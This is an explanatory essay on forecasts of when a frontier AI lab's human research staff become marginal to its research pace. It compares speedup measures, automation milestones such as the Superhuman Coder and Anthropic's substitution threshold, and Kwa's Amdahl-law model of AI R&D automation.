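# Forecasts of when human staff become marginal to a frontier AI lab's research pace

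## What a lab's research pace depends on

A frontier AI lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models that are among the most capable in the world. Its research pace is how fast those models improve. For most of the field's history, that pace depended on how many good researchers a lab employed and how many chips it could buy. AI systems now do a good deal of the research work too, and several groups have forecast when these systems could replace a lab's programmers or researchers. These forecasts address only indirectly when a lab could lose most of its human researchers and still improve its models at nearly the same pace.

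The question matters partly because staff who threaten to leave can influence a lab only while it needs them. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist who has invested in AI for more than a decade attributes lab staff's power to supply and demand. Very few people can improve a state-of-the-art model, and their training takes years, so a lab cannot easily replace them. One technologist told the investor that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build such a model, though the number has since grown.

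OpenAI's staff used this power in November 2023. The board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on Friday the 17th. By the end of the following Monday, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the three directors holding out resigned and reinstated Altman. He returned on 22 November. Investors were also pressing the board, so the letter was not the only reason for his return. But losing 97% of its employees would have left OpenAI with little except code, contracts and trained models.

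The protests of autumn 2026 were about the research itself. They followed a July statement, "Pacing the Frontier", in which more than 1,200 employees of leading labs asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. Fortune (2026) listed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what their makers intend, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that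 AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) points out that this time key people who stayed at the company publicly agreed.

It is hard to say how much the protesters achieved. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised, and that the company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. Employees say they helped cause these changes. An OpenAI spokesperson attributed them to what the company was seeing in its own technology, and people close to the labs also pointed to the political backlash against AI. OpenAI also showed that its tolerance had limits when it fired three employees on 1 October for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Still, Curi, like the Brookings commentary,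 attributes the researchers' leverage to a shortage of top researchers so severe that their pay packages have reached hundreds of millions of dollars.

The two camps disagree about what happens next. The Brookings commentary ends with the prediction that the power of AI talent "will only grow over time" as AI becomes more powerful. Lab employees who spoke to CNN in September 2026, in an article quoted in Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), feared the reverse. One researcher who had recently left a top lab expected staff to lose much of their bargaining power once models could do many of their jobs equally well. Both could be right at different times. While AI makes researchers more productive but cannot replace them, better AI increases how much a resignation slows the lab's research. Once AI can take over the researcher's work, further improvements reduce that effect. A mass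 departure could also lose the lab customers, anger regulators or weaken safety work, but these harms are separate from a loss of research pace.

### How the research gets done

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides AI research into four stages: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn mathematics faster if it saw easier problems first. A person or an AI agent writes the code to reorder the training data, trains one small model with the new order and one without it, and watches both runs for crashes. The next step is to analyse the results, since a better score could be luck, or the gain could vanish in larger models. If the gain holds in trials at larger sizes, the lab uses the method to train its next main model. That model then does part of the work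 in the next round of research, and the cycle repeats.

Labs traditionally split these jobs between research scientists and research engineers. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the division. Scientists form hypotheses, choose among ideas, interpret surprises and decide which projects get computing power. Engineers write the code, fix bugs, look after running experiments and build datasets. At the time of the workshop, AI helped most with the engineers' work. One lab employee described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone. AI also filtered training data and graded answers, which had previously required human judgement. AI helped less with analysis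 and choosing ideas, where one bad decision can waste weeks of everybody else's work.

This loop has three inputs. Labour is the work of people and AI systems. Experiment compute is the computing power a lab uses to try out ideas, like the pairs of small models in the mathematics example. Training compute is the computing power that goes into the main models. Labour and compute overlap, because AI workers run on chips too. A lab that wants ten times as many AI researchers has to buy more chips or take them from experiments, training or paying customers.

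A lab can improve its next model by using more training compute or by using it more efficiently. *Effective compute* accounts for both by multiplying training compute by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Toner and colleagues note that some companies track how much compute a model needs to reach a fixed training loss, which is a measure of its errors in predicting its training data. If a new method reaches the same loss with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. A lab that uses this method and three times as many chip-hours has six times the effective compute. Effective compute captures some advances poorly. For example, better software tools around a finished model can make the model far more useful without changing its training loss.

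### Three ratios that share the name "speedup"

When a company or a forecaster reports that AI has made research "three times faster", the number can mean at least three things. *Labour uplift* is how many times faster staff get their work done with AI than without it. *Software speedup* is how many times faster the lab's algorithms improve. *Progress speedup* is how many times faster the lab's AI capabilities improve overall, including gains from larger training runs.

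An imaginary lab shows how far apart they can lie. With AI help its staff finish in one day what used to take four. Their experiments, however, still queue for the same chips, so the lab finds better algorithms only twice as fast. Larger training runs, meanwhile, depend on deliveries of hardware, and AI help for researchers does nothing to hurry those. Forecasters usually count progress in doublings of effective compute, and in doublings the lab's year looks like this:

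| | Without AI help | With AI help | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Days of staff time per task | 4 | 1 | labour uplift: 4 |
| Doublings a year from better algorithms | 2 | 4 | software speedup: 2 |
| Doublings a year from larger training runs | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Doublings a year in total | 4 | 6 | progress speedup: 1.5 |

So a fourfold gain for the staff becomes a 50% gain for the lab. The numbers are invented, but gains typically shrink in this order, because each step from the individual's work to the lab's overall progress adds something that AI help does not speed up. Real figures often cover an even narrower slice. According to an Anthropic document quoted by Toner and colleagues, the company's security engineers resolve certain problems three times as quickly with its coding tool. These problems used to take 10 to 15 minutes of reading through code. That is a labour uplift of three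 on one kind of task, and nobody could infer from it how fast Anthropic's models are improving.

A forecaster must also choose a baseline for today's pace, either the pace a few years ago, before AI helped much, or the pace the same lab would have today if it lost its AI tools. The first comparison also includes the effects of other changes, such as a larger staff and more chips.

More importantly, all three ratios compare a lab that has AI help with one that doesn't, so they don't measure how much a lab would slow down if it lost its staff. In the imaginary lab, removing the AI would cut progress by a third, from six doublings a year to four. The effect of losing the staff depends on whether the AI could continue the research alone, which the table doesn't show. A lab could get a large speedup from AI and still stop making progress without its staff.

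### A formula for research output

At the Georgetown workshop, participants with different pictures of automation in their heads kept talking past one another. Writing the relation between inputs and research as a formula makes it easier to find where people disagree. Many forecasters start from this one:

research output = labour^α × compute^ζ

Economists call it the Cobb-Douglas form, after Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas, who applied it to American manufacturing in 1928. Output means the amount of useful research a lab does in, say, a month, and compute means experiment compute. Each quantity is measured relative to its starting value, which is set to 1. The exponents α (alpha) and ζ (zeta) set how strongly output responds to each input.

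If the exponent α were 1, doubling the labour would double the research output. When α is below 1, each addition of labour brings less than the one before, because extra workers have to share the same chips and increasingly duplicate each other's efforts. If α is ½, four times the labour gives 4^½ = 2 times the output, which is why the imaginary lab's fourfold labour uplift produced a twofold software speedup. The value of α matters a great deal once AI labour becomes abundant. With compute unchanged, a hundredfold increase in labour multiplies output by about 4 if α is 0.3, by 10 if α is 0.5, and by about 40 if α is 0.8.

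By the same arithmetic, if a lab loses half its total labour, output falls by 19% when α is 0.3, by 29% when it is 0.5 and by 43% when it is 0.8. Assuming a low α therefore lowers both the estimated value of AI labour and the estimated harm from losing labour. Labour in the formula is a single number that combines people and AI, and the hard part is knowing how to combine them, so these percentages don't give the effect of losing half the people.

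A lab's research pace depends partly on *substitutability*, which is how far more of one input can make up for less of another. If AI could do everything a departing researcher did, substitutability would be high, because the lab would only have to run more copies of it. Substitutability would be low if only that researcher could tell a real result from a fluke, since more copies would just produce more results that nobody could judge. Labour can also substitute for some compute. Researchers short of chips can plan more carefully, test ideas on smaller models and write more efficient code. The Cobb-Douglas form assumes that extra labour can always make up for lost compute. When both exponents are ½, a lab with a quarter of its former compute needs four times the labour to get back to its old output. But if some ideas can be judged only in large experiments, then past a certain point no amount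 of extra labour will replace the missing chips.

As a field uses up its easier ideas, it needs more research to get the same improvement in its algorithms, and forecasters generally add a separate term for this. A lab whose research output doubles and stays at that level will at first improve its software twice as fast, but the advantage may shrink.

### How forecasters measure AI ability

To turn such a formula into dates, forecasters also need to know how capable AI systems are and how quickly they are improving. They often use two measures.

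The first measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to AI agents, and fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time people needed. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Chan and colleagues report that, around the start of 2026, the most advanced model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that took human experts an hour and 10 minutes. That length measures the difficulty of the tasks, and the model itself may have needed far less time. Later models have passed that figure. Toner and colleagues value the measure because it has grown fairly steadily, but they expect a high degree of automation to require reliable work on tasks that take people several months.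 They also warn that test suites contain too few "messy" tasks, with vague goals, a lot of context and no clear mark of success. Much of a research scientist's work is of this kind.

The second measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models, chips and benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability). Epoch AI uses the scores of many models on many benchmarks to estimate a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model, so that a model does well on tests far below its ability and badly on tests far above it. The index consists of these ability estimates, placed on a common scale. Its main advantage is that models from different years get comparable scores even if they never took the same test, and the trend continues after older tests become too easy. But its points have no natural unit, so a forecaster needs another source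 to convert a ten-point rise into research output.

Two other groups do much of that converting. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. It also uses quantitative models of trends in AI ability to estimate when milestones will be reached, such as when a leading lab would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. Forethought, a research nonprofit based in Oxford, studies how fast software could improve once AI does most of the research, and whether the supply of chips for experiments would limit that speed.

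## When staff count as marginal, and what the published milestones say

Speedup ratios compare a lab's pace with and without AI, whereas a mass resignation would remove the staff and leave the AI. To put both cases on one scale, let P(H, A) be a lab's research pace with human staff H and AI systems A, measured, for instance, in doublings of effective compute per year. P(H, 0) is then the same staff's pace without AI, and P(0, A) is the AI systems' pace with no research staff. The lab has the same chips in every case but may use them differently. Without staff, it might run more copies of its AI and fewer experiments.

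Staff are marginal if the pace after they leave stays close to P(H, A). With a cut-off of 10%, the whole research staff is marginal when

P(0, A) ≥ 0.9 × P(H, A)

The closest published match to this test is in a post by METR researcher Ajeya Cotra on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Cotra counts AI research as fully automated once the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of technical progress. Cotra calls the 25% cut-off "pretty arbitrary". A 10% cut-off is arbitrary too, and because it is stricter, it gives a later date.

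### Why the replacement milestone usually comes first

A replacement milestone instead marks the point at which a lab would rather lose its people than its AI, which happens when P(0, A) first exceeds P(H, 0). This comparison leaves out the lab's actual pace, P(H, A).

An imaginary lab might have a pace of 1 with only its staff, 1.2 with only its AI, and 4 with both. It has passed the milestone, because 1.2 is more than 1. But if all the staff leave, its pace drops from 4 to 1.2, a loss of 70%. Losing the AI would be slightly worse, at 75%, so the lab would be right to prefer losing its staff, but either loss would put it far behind its competitors.

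The two losses add up to much more than 100% because people and machines make each other more productive, so losing either can destroy most of the output. Cotra's example is farming. Modern farms' yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machines, and they would fall by 100% without people because the machines would sit idle.

Cotra names three points on the way to full automation. At *adequacy*, AI alone can make some progress, however slowly. At *parity*, losing the AI would hurt more than losing the people, which is the replacement milestone again. At *supremacy*, the work would go faster if the people left. Staff become marginal somewhere between parity and supremacy, as in this invented history of one lab:

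| Stage | Staff alone | AI alone | Both together | Effect of losing all staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before adequacy | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | −100% |
| Adequacy | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | −95% |
| Parity | 1 | 1.2 | 4 | −70% |
| Staff marginal | 1 | 9.2 | 10 | −8% |
| Supremacy | 1 | 12 | 11.5 | +4% |

When writing the post, Cotra thought AI had probably not reached even adequacy at AI research, and that large teams of agents left to themselves would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. Cotra was not sure of this, and pointed out that we may not notice when adequacy arrives, because no lab would hand its research to AI that could barely do it.

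The whole staff can become marginal before the milestone, but only when AI alone is already within 10% of it. A lab can always leave its AI unused, so P(H, A) is at least as large as P(H, 0). If AI alone reaches 90% of P(H, A), it therefore reaches at least 90% of P(H, 0). If AI makes the lab *s* times as fast as it would be without AI, the staff become marginal only when AI alone reaches 0.9 × *s* times the pace of the staff alone. This is past the milestone if *s* is above 1.11, and the larger the speedup, the further past the milestone it is. When *s* is 4, as in the first example, AI alone has to be 3.6 times as fast as the staff alone.

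### When some people stay

All this assumes that everyone leaves, but some staff usually stay after a mass resignation. If H′ stands for those who stay, the staff who leave are marginal when P(H′, A) ≥ 0.9 × P(H, A). This can happen long before the replacement milestone.

Imagine a lab with 1,000 researchers and a pace of 4. Its AI writes the code, runs the experiments and reports the results, but it often can't tell which results to trust. Fifty people do nearly all of that judging. Without any staff the AI would soon go astray and manage a pace of perhaps 0.1, so the milestone is a long way off. Yet if 900 of the others leave and the 50 stay, the pace might fall only to 3.7, a loss of 7.5%. If the 50 leave instead, and 950 stay, the damage could be far greater. (The example assumes that the 50 have time to judge everything themselves, and that they did not depend on the others for their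 ideas.)

The number of people who leave is therefore a poor guide to the harm, and a lab can't estimate the harm by adding up the effect of each departure. If ten people know how to interpret its largest experiments, any one of them can leave without much effect, but the work may stop if all ten leave together. In November 2023, all but 23 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed the letter threatening to quit. Those 23 could not have kept up the company's pace with the AI of that time. Whether 23 people could do so with AI that lacked only good judgement would depend on which people stayed.

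### The first weeks and the lasting effect

A lab's research pace just after staff leave may not show how much it needed them. Experiments already under way keep running, so a lab that is about to stall may keep up its pace for a while. The pace may also drop sharply at first in a lab that can do well without the people who left, because somebody has to reassign their projects, work out what they never wrote down and give AI agents the instructions that people used to pass on in conversation.

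P is therefore best defined as the pace a lab can sustain after it has reorganised, with the interruption counted separately as a one-off loss. If research stops for six weeks, the lab loses about 12% of a year's progress, but its later pace may be unaffected. If AI has made the lab four times as fast, it loses as much progress in those six weeks as it would have made in 24 weeks without AI. The threat of an interruption could therefore give staff some bargaining power even after they had become marginal to the lab's lasting pace. A lasting loss of pace can grow over time, because a slower lab also has to wait longer for its next and better AI researchers.

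### What the milestones compare

Few published milestones compare anything with P(H, A), the pace of staff and AI together. Some compare AI alone with people alone. Others concern the tasks AI can do, or the pace of a lab that still has all its staff.

| Milestone | Comparison | Staff covered | Speed and cost required | Would these staff be marginal? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman coder (SC) | AI against the company's best engineer | Engineers, for coding only | 30 agents per engineer, each 30 times as fast, on 5% of the company's compute | Yes, as coders |
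| Automated Coder (AC) | AI alone against human coders alone | Software engineers | Equal output, on 5% of compute | Not necessarily |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI alone against top researchers without AI | All researchers | 1% of compute for choosing and interpreting experiments, 5% for coding | Probably, but the definition doesn't guarantee it |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | AI against the best researcher, with a large margin | All researchers | Same as SAR | Very probably |
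| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI against top experts in most fields | Remote workers in general | Any 10% of US remote jobs, on half of US AI compute | Probably, if the lab can afford it |
| Forethought's ASARA | AI against any remote research worker | All remote research staff | None stated | Yes, if the lab can run enough copies |
| OpenAI's automated research intern | AI against well-defined tasks of up to a few days | No complete job | None stated | No |
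| OpenAI's automated AI researcher | None with staff | None specified | None stated | Unclear, since people still supervise |
| Anthropic's substitution threshold | AI against the whole research staff | Research scientists and engineers | At most five times the cost | Yes, unless the cost slows research |
| Anthropic's acceleration threshold | The lab's pace against its pace before AI helped much | None | Twice the earlier pace | Not implied |

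### Coders

The AI Futures Project's oldest milestone is the superhuman coder of *AI 2027*. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines it as an AI that the company could run as 30 agents for every human research engineer, using 5% of its compute. On average, each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, in any field the company's researchers work in. Speed here means how long a task takes, not how quickly the AI writes or thinks.

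If a lab has 30 times as many agents as engineers, and each agent works 30 times as fast as an engineer, the agents can do at least 900 times as much coding as the engineers. If every engineer left, the lab would lose about a thousandth of its coding capacity, so the engineers would be marginal as coders, whatever else they contributed.

A superhuman coder would not make researchers marginal, because the definition covers carrying out experiments but not coming up with ideas or ranking them. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) expected that elite human scientists would usually still direct large teams of agents. They estimated that a superhuman coder would make software progress five times as fast, so a lab would get as much done in one week as it would in five weeks using only AI from 2024 or earlier. Coding might go about 100 times as fast, but the lab would still have to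 wait for experiments and discuss the results. The fivefold estimate also assumes that the scientists are still there. However, Kokotajlo and Lifland put a 15% chance on the first superhuman coder already being able, or very nearly able, to do the researchers' work as well.

By December 2025 the AI Futures Project had moved to a less demanding milestone, the Automated Coder. According to its *AI Futures Model* (2025), an Automated Coder in a present-day lab would be as productive without human coders as the human coders would be without AI. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe the milestone as the point when the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

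Their own numbers suggest that the coders might still matter a great deal when the AC arrives. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will by then be making the company's software engineers 20 times as fast, and the full model's figure is 32 times. But by definition, AI alone will only just match the coders working without AI. Taken literally, Kokotajlo's estimate implies that losing the coders would cut coding speed by 95%, from 20 times their speed without AI to 1 times. Research would slow down by less than that, because it also depends on experiments and ideas, and the AI might soon improve enough to close the gap.

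A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that no company really faces the milestone's choice, and that a company that did would fall behind whichever option it took. The reader also found it unclear whether the milestone meant that firing the engineers would be a catastrophe, a big but manageable setback or no loss at all. Someone replying in the thread conceded the weaknesses but said the alternatives had all seemed worse. Another reader proposed comparing a company's spending on AI with its payroll. That would be easier to observe, but it would measure how much the company values its AI rather than how it would do without its engineers.

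### Researchers

The Superhuman AI Researcher must also have research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and interpreting their results. Kokotajlo and Lifland's original definition, from April 2025, required the AI to do the best human researcher's job 30 times as fast and with 30 times as many copies. It also had to do the same, on average, for the jobs of other top researchers with different skills.

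The AI Futures Project has since dropped the two factors of 30. A SAR must now qualify as an AC and, using 1% of the company's compute, match the research taste of a staff in which every researcher is as skilled as the company's best. The compute budget is smaller because people currently spend more of their working time on coding than on choosing experiments. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the milestone roughly as the point where a company would rather fire all its researchers and rely on AI than have a team of the world's best researchers with no AI.

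This is a harder test than matching a lab's own staff, but it still leaves out people and AI working together. Suppose the world's best team would be twice as fast as the lab's own staff, both without AI. AI working alone passes the test if it is 2.1 times as fast as those staff. But if the staff and AI together are 4 times as fast, losing the staff would cut the lab's pace by nearly half.

The AI Futures Project nevertheless writes that a SAR makes all human researchers obsolete. This would be hard to dispute if research taste were one skill, as in the project's model, because an AI with the best researcher's taste would gain little from an average researcher's advice. The claim is less certain if taste has many parts, because an AI could match the best researchers overall and still misread certain kinds of results that an ordinary researcher would read correctly. The old requirements gave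 more protection against such mistakes, since a lab with hundreds of times its former research capacity could waste much of it and still do far more research than before. Dropping those requirements made the milestone easier to reach, but also made it weaker evidence that human researchers are obsolete.

A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) has the same compute budget as a SAR, and its lead over the company's best researcher is twice that person's lead over the median one. The current definition measures these leads in standard deviations, so if the best researcher is 3 standard deviations above the median, a SIAR has to be 9 above it (3 plus twice 3). It is hard to see what the staff would add to an AI with a lead that large, although this definition, too, includes no comparison with people and AI working together.

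TED-AI is a milestone for the economy more than for a lab. It means AI that equals or beats the leading human experts in almost every kind of mental work. Under the more exact definition, the AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It needn't do all of these jobs at once, but it must be able to do any 10% of them using half of the country's AI computing power. The three months allow for some of the reorganising that a lab would face after a mass departure of staff.

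An AI could qualify as TED-AI without making a lab's staff marginal, for two reasons. Frontier AI researchers are a small enough group that they could, in principle, fall within the remaining 5% of jobs. The definition also lets an AI use up to half of a country's AI compute, so an AI could qualify while needing too much compute to replace a lab's researchers. Neither seems likely to matter much in practice if AI is already better than top experts at nearly everything else, and the AI Futures Project places TED-AI in the period after SAR.

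Forethought's milestone is the broadest. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) define ASARA (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation) as systems that can fully automate all the tasks involved in AI research and development. Such systems could replace any remote research worker at a leading company. If AI can do everything the staff do, losing them can slow research only if the lab cannot run enough copies or cannot run them fast enough. The definition does not specify how many copies the lab must be able to run, or how fast. However, Eth and Davidson argue that soon after ASARA arrives, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today. If they are right, remote research staff would be marginal almost from the start.

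### The labs' own thresholds

OpenAI's goals describe what a system can do and do not compare it with the staff as a whole. *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an automated research intern as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached this goal. People still set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. In the preceding six months, they had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

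OpenAI also reported that its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, so it does not mean that agents could replace three quarters of the researchers.

OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Sam Altman described it as a "legitimate AI researcher" when he announced the target in October 2025. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, explains this as AI that can handle entire research projects by itself. OpenAI later described the system as working "under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment, which leaves the purpose of the supervision unclear. Research will slow down without people if they have to catch bad ideas before they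 waste compute, but if they are there only to keep the system safe, removing them would be reckless and yet might not slow research at all.

OpenAI also has a safety threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique of the policy, describes one trigger for the "Critical" level as a fivefold acceleration from one model generation to the next, sustained for several months. The critique objects that OpenAI hasn't defined a generational improvement or "several months". At the Critical level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during a model's development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. A lab could reach a fivefold acceleration while still needing all its researchers.

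Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, has a threshold for automated AI research that comes much closer to the marginality test. Meeting either of two conditions is enough to reach it. One is that Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. If "fully substitute" means doing everything these people now contribute alongside AI, then P(0, A) equals P(H, A) and, leaving cost aside, the staff are marginal.

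The cost of replacing staff with AI could still make a difference. Suppose a lab spends 10% of its research budget on staff and 90% on experiment compute. AI replacements that cost five times as much as the staff would take 50% of the budget and leave 50% for experiments. In the Cobb-Douglas formula with a compute exponent of ½, research output would fall by about a quarter, even if the AI did the work as well as the staff had. The lab would need more money or cheaper AI to stay within 10% of its old pace.

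Anthropic's other condition is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Aggregate capabilities must improve twice as fast as the company would otherwise expect and twice as fast as the best extended rate it saw before AI contributed much, measured over at least three model generations. Automation must be a plausible major cause, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration. Earlier wording could also have meant a doubling of researchers' productivity, but Anthropic (2026) ruled out that reading in April.

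The difference between the two readings is large. In Anthropic's example, a lab used to triple both its compute and its algorithmic efficiency each year, for a ninefold total gain. Doubling that rate means two years of progress in one, or an 81-fold gain. If compute still only triples, algorithmic efficiency must rise 27-fold in a year, which is three years' worth of software progress. With a labour exponent of ½, that takes about nine times the labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, does a similar calculation and gets a labour uplift of about four to nine. Cotra then raises the estimate to perhaps ten, because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner.

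Cotra argues that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. But a tenfold uplift could come from AI that does nine tenths of the researchers' old work and cannot do the rest, in which case research would stop without the researchers.

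## Why the last unautomated tasks keep people essential

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, explains how a lab can gain a tenfold uplift from AI and still depend entirely on its staff. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that can run side by side. The parts that must run one after another take as long as before, which limits the speed of the whole program. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies the same reasoning to people working with AI, where the decisions that need human judgement are the parts that don't speed up.

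### From uplift to automated share

Suppose a project takes 100 days of staff time, and AI takes over tasks that used to fill 90 of those days and does them almost instantly. The staff need 10 days for the rest, so they finish ten times as fast. Let f be the automated share, meaning the fraction of the work, weighted by the human time it used to take, that AI does without people. Then

labour uplift = 1 / (1 − f)

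and, turning the formula round, f = 1 − 1/uplift.

| Labour uplift | Automated share | Staff time left from 100 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 50 days |
| 5 | 80% | 20 days |
| 10 | 90% | 10 days |
| 20 | 95% | 5 days |
| 32 | 97% | 3 days |
| 100 | 99% | 1 day |

Automating the first half of the work doubles the staff's speed, and raising the automated share from 90% to 95% also doubles it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) argues that labs therefore gain more and more from removing the human steps that remain. It quotes an Anthropic figure that sessions of its Claude models spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Without the waiting, a session would finish in about a fifth of the time. The lab would not necessarily be five times as fast, because a researcher with many sessions open loses little when some of them wait.

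Converting uplift to an automated share gives only a rough estimate, partly because the formula ignores the time AI takes. If AI does 90% of the work at ten times human speed, the 100-day project takes 19 days. That is an uplift of 5.3, which the formula converts to a share of 81% instead of 90%. AI can also speed people up without replacing them. If staff still do every task themselves but in half the time, the uplift is 2 and the automated share is zero. Finally, AI may do work that nobody did before. In 1988 John Gustafson objected to Amdahl's law on the grounds that people with a faster computer usually take on a bigger problem. Similarly, researchers with AI agents run checks and build tools that they would once have skipped, so AI can do most of the lab's work without having taken over most of what the staff used to do.

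With those reservations, the formula shows roughly how much work must be automated to reach each milestone. Kokotajlo's median estimate of a 20-fold coding uplift when the Automated Coder arrives corresponds to automating 95% of coding, and the full AI Futures Model's 32-fold figure to 97%. Cotra's estimate of a tenfold uplift at Anthropic corresponds to automating 90% of research work. AI 2027 associates a superhuman coder with a fivefold speedup in *progress*. This requires more automation than the 80% in the table because progress also depends on compute and data, as Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, points out in *When Decades Become Days* (2025). With a labour exponent of ½, a fivefold speedup in research output requires 25 times the labour, or an automated share of 96%. With an exponent of 0.35, the required share is about 99%.

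### Kwa's model

In February 2026, METR researcher Thomas Kwa built a forecasting model on the strictest form of Amdahl's law. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* describes the model, which is based on the AI Futures Model but has eight parameters instead of 33.

The first equation gives research output, R:

R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

This is the Cobb-Douglas formula with L / (1 − f) as the labour term, where L is the number of human staff and C is compute. People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, so as f rises, the same L people concentrate on a smaller share of the work and each remaining task gets more of their labour. The formula leaves out AI labour because Kwa assumes that AI does its own tasks so fast that people never have to wait for it.

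The second equation turns research into better software:

S′ = R × S^(1 − β)

S is the efficiency of the lab's algorithms and S′ is how fast that efficiency improves. Dividing both sides by S gives a growth rate of R / S^β, so research output has to keep increasing for software to improve at a constant percentage rate. If β is 0.5, a lab whose algorithms have become four times as efficient needs twice the research output to maintain its old growth rate.

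The third equation closes the loop by relating automation to AI ability:

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

C × S is effective compute, and E is the level of effective compute at which AI can do half of the research tasks. The function σ is the S-shaped logistic curve, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), and v sets how steep it is. Each time effective compute grows by a factor of e^(1/v), the automated share rises, from 50% to 73%, then to 88%, 95% and 98%. Each increase removes roughly half or more of the remaining human work, but the share never reaches 100%.

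Kwa chose these values, mostly as educated guesses drawn from other models and from asking colleagues:

| Quantity | Value or range |
| --- | --- |
| Automated share f in January 2026 | 25% to 50% (uplift of 1.33 to 2) |
| Growth in software efficiency in January 2026 | 5 times a year |
| 1/v, the slowness of automation | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour's part of the exponents, α / (α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
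| Sum of the exponents, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| β, the rate at which improvements get harder | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human staff L | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Compute C | Grows 2.6 times a year until 2029, then more slowly, from 2 times a year in 2030 down to 1.25 times in 2058 |

To take AI from half of the research tasks to 99% of them, effective compute has to grow about a thousandfold at the fast end of the range for 1/v and more than 200-million-fold at the slow end.

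Kwa ran the model many times with values drawn at random from these ranges. In the median run, AI does 99% of research work in 2032 (the note gives both the middle and the end of the year). By 2035, research output in most runs is 300 to 3,000 times as high. Kwa puts little weight on the exact date, having spent about 15 hours on the project. Several assumptions are deliberately conservative, including that AI never does all the work. The Cobb-Douglas form instead favours faster progress, because it lets ever more compute make up for scarce labour.

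Kwa also varied one parameter at a time. Slower automation and a higher β delay the 99% date most, but a β of 0.9 moves the median only to 2034, and 1/v has to exceed 3.6 before the date slips to 2036. Labour's share of the exponents hardly affects the date, because compute and AI-assisted labour are both growing quickly, so research speeds up regardless of which counts for more. In a mass resignation, though, only labour falls, so labour's share matters more than any other parameter.

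### What a departure would do in the model

Kwa's note does not discuss resignations. The calculation below derives their effect from its equations and is not a claim of Kwa's.

Suppose 90% of the staff leave, and the lab keeps its compute and its AI. L drops to a tenth of its former value, so research output drops to 0.1^α of its former value. The automated share cancels out, because it is the same before and after the resignations. Multiplying Kwa's ranges for the exponents puts α between about 0.10 and 0.35, so the lab keeps between roughly 80% and 45% of its research output:

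| Staff who leave | Output left if α = 0.10 | If α = 0.20 | If α = 0.35 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 93% | 87% | 78% |
| 90% | 79% | 63% | 45% |
| 99% | 63% | 40% | 20% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

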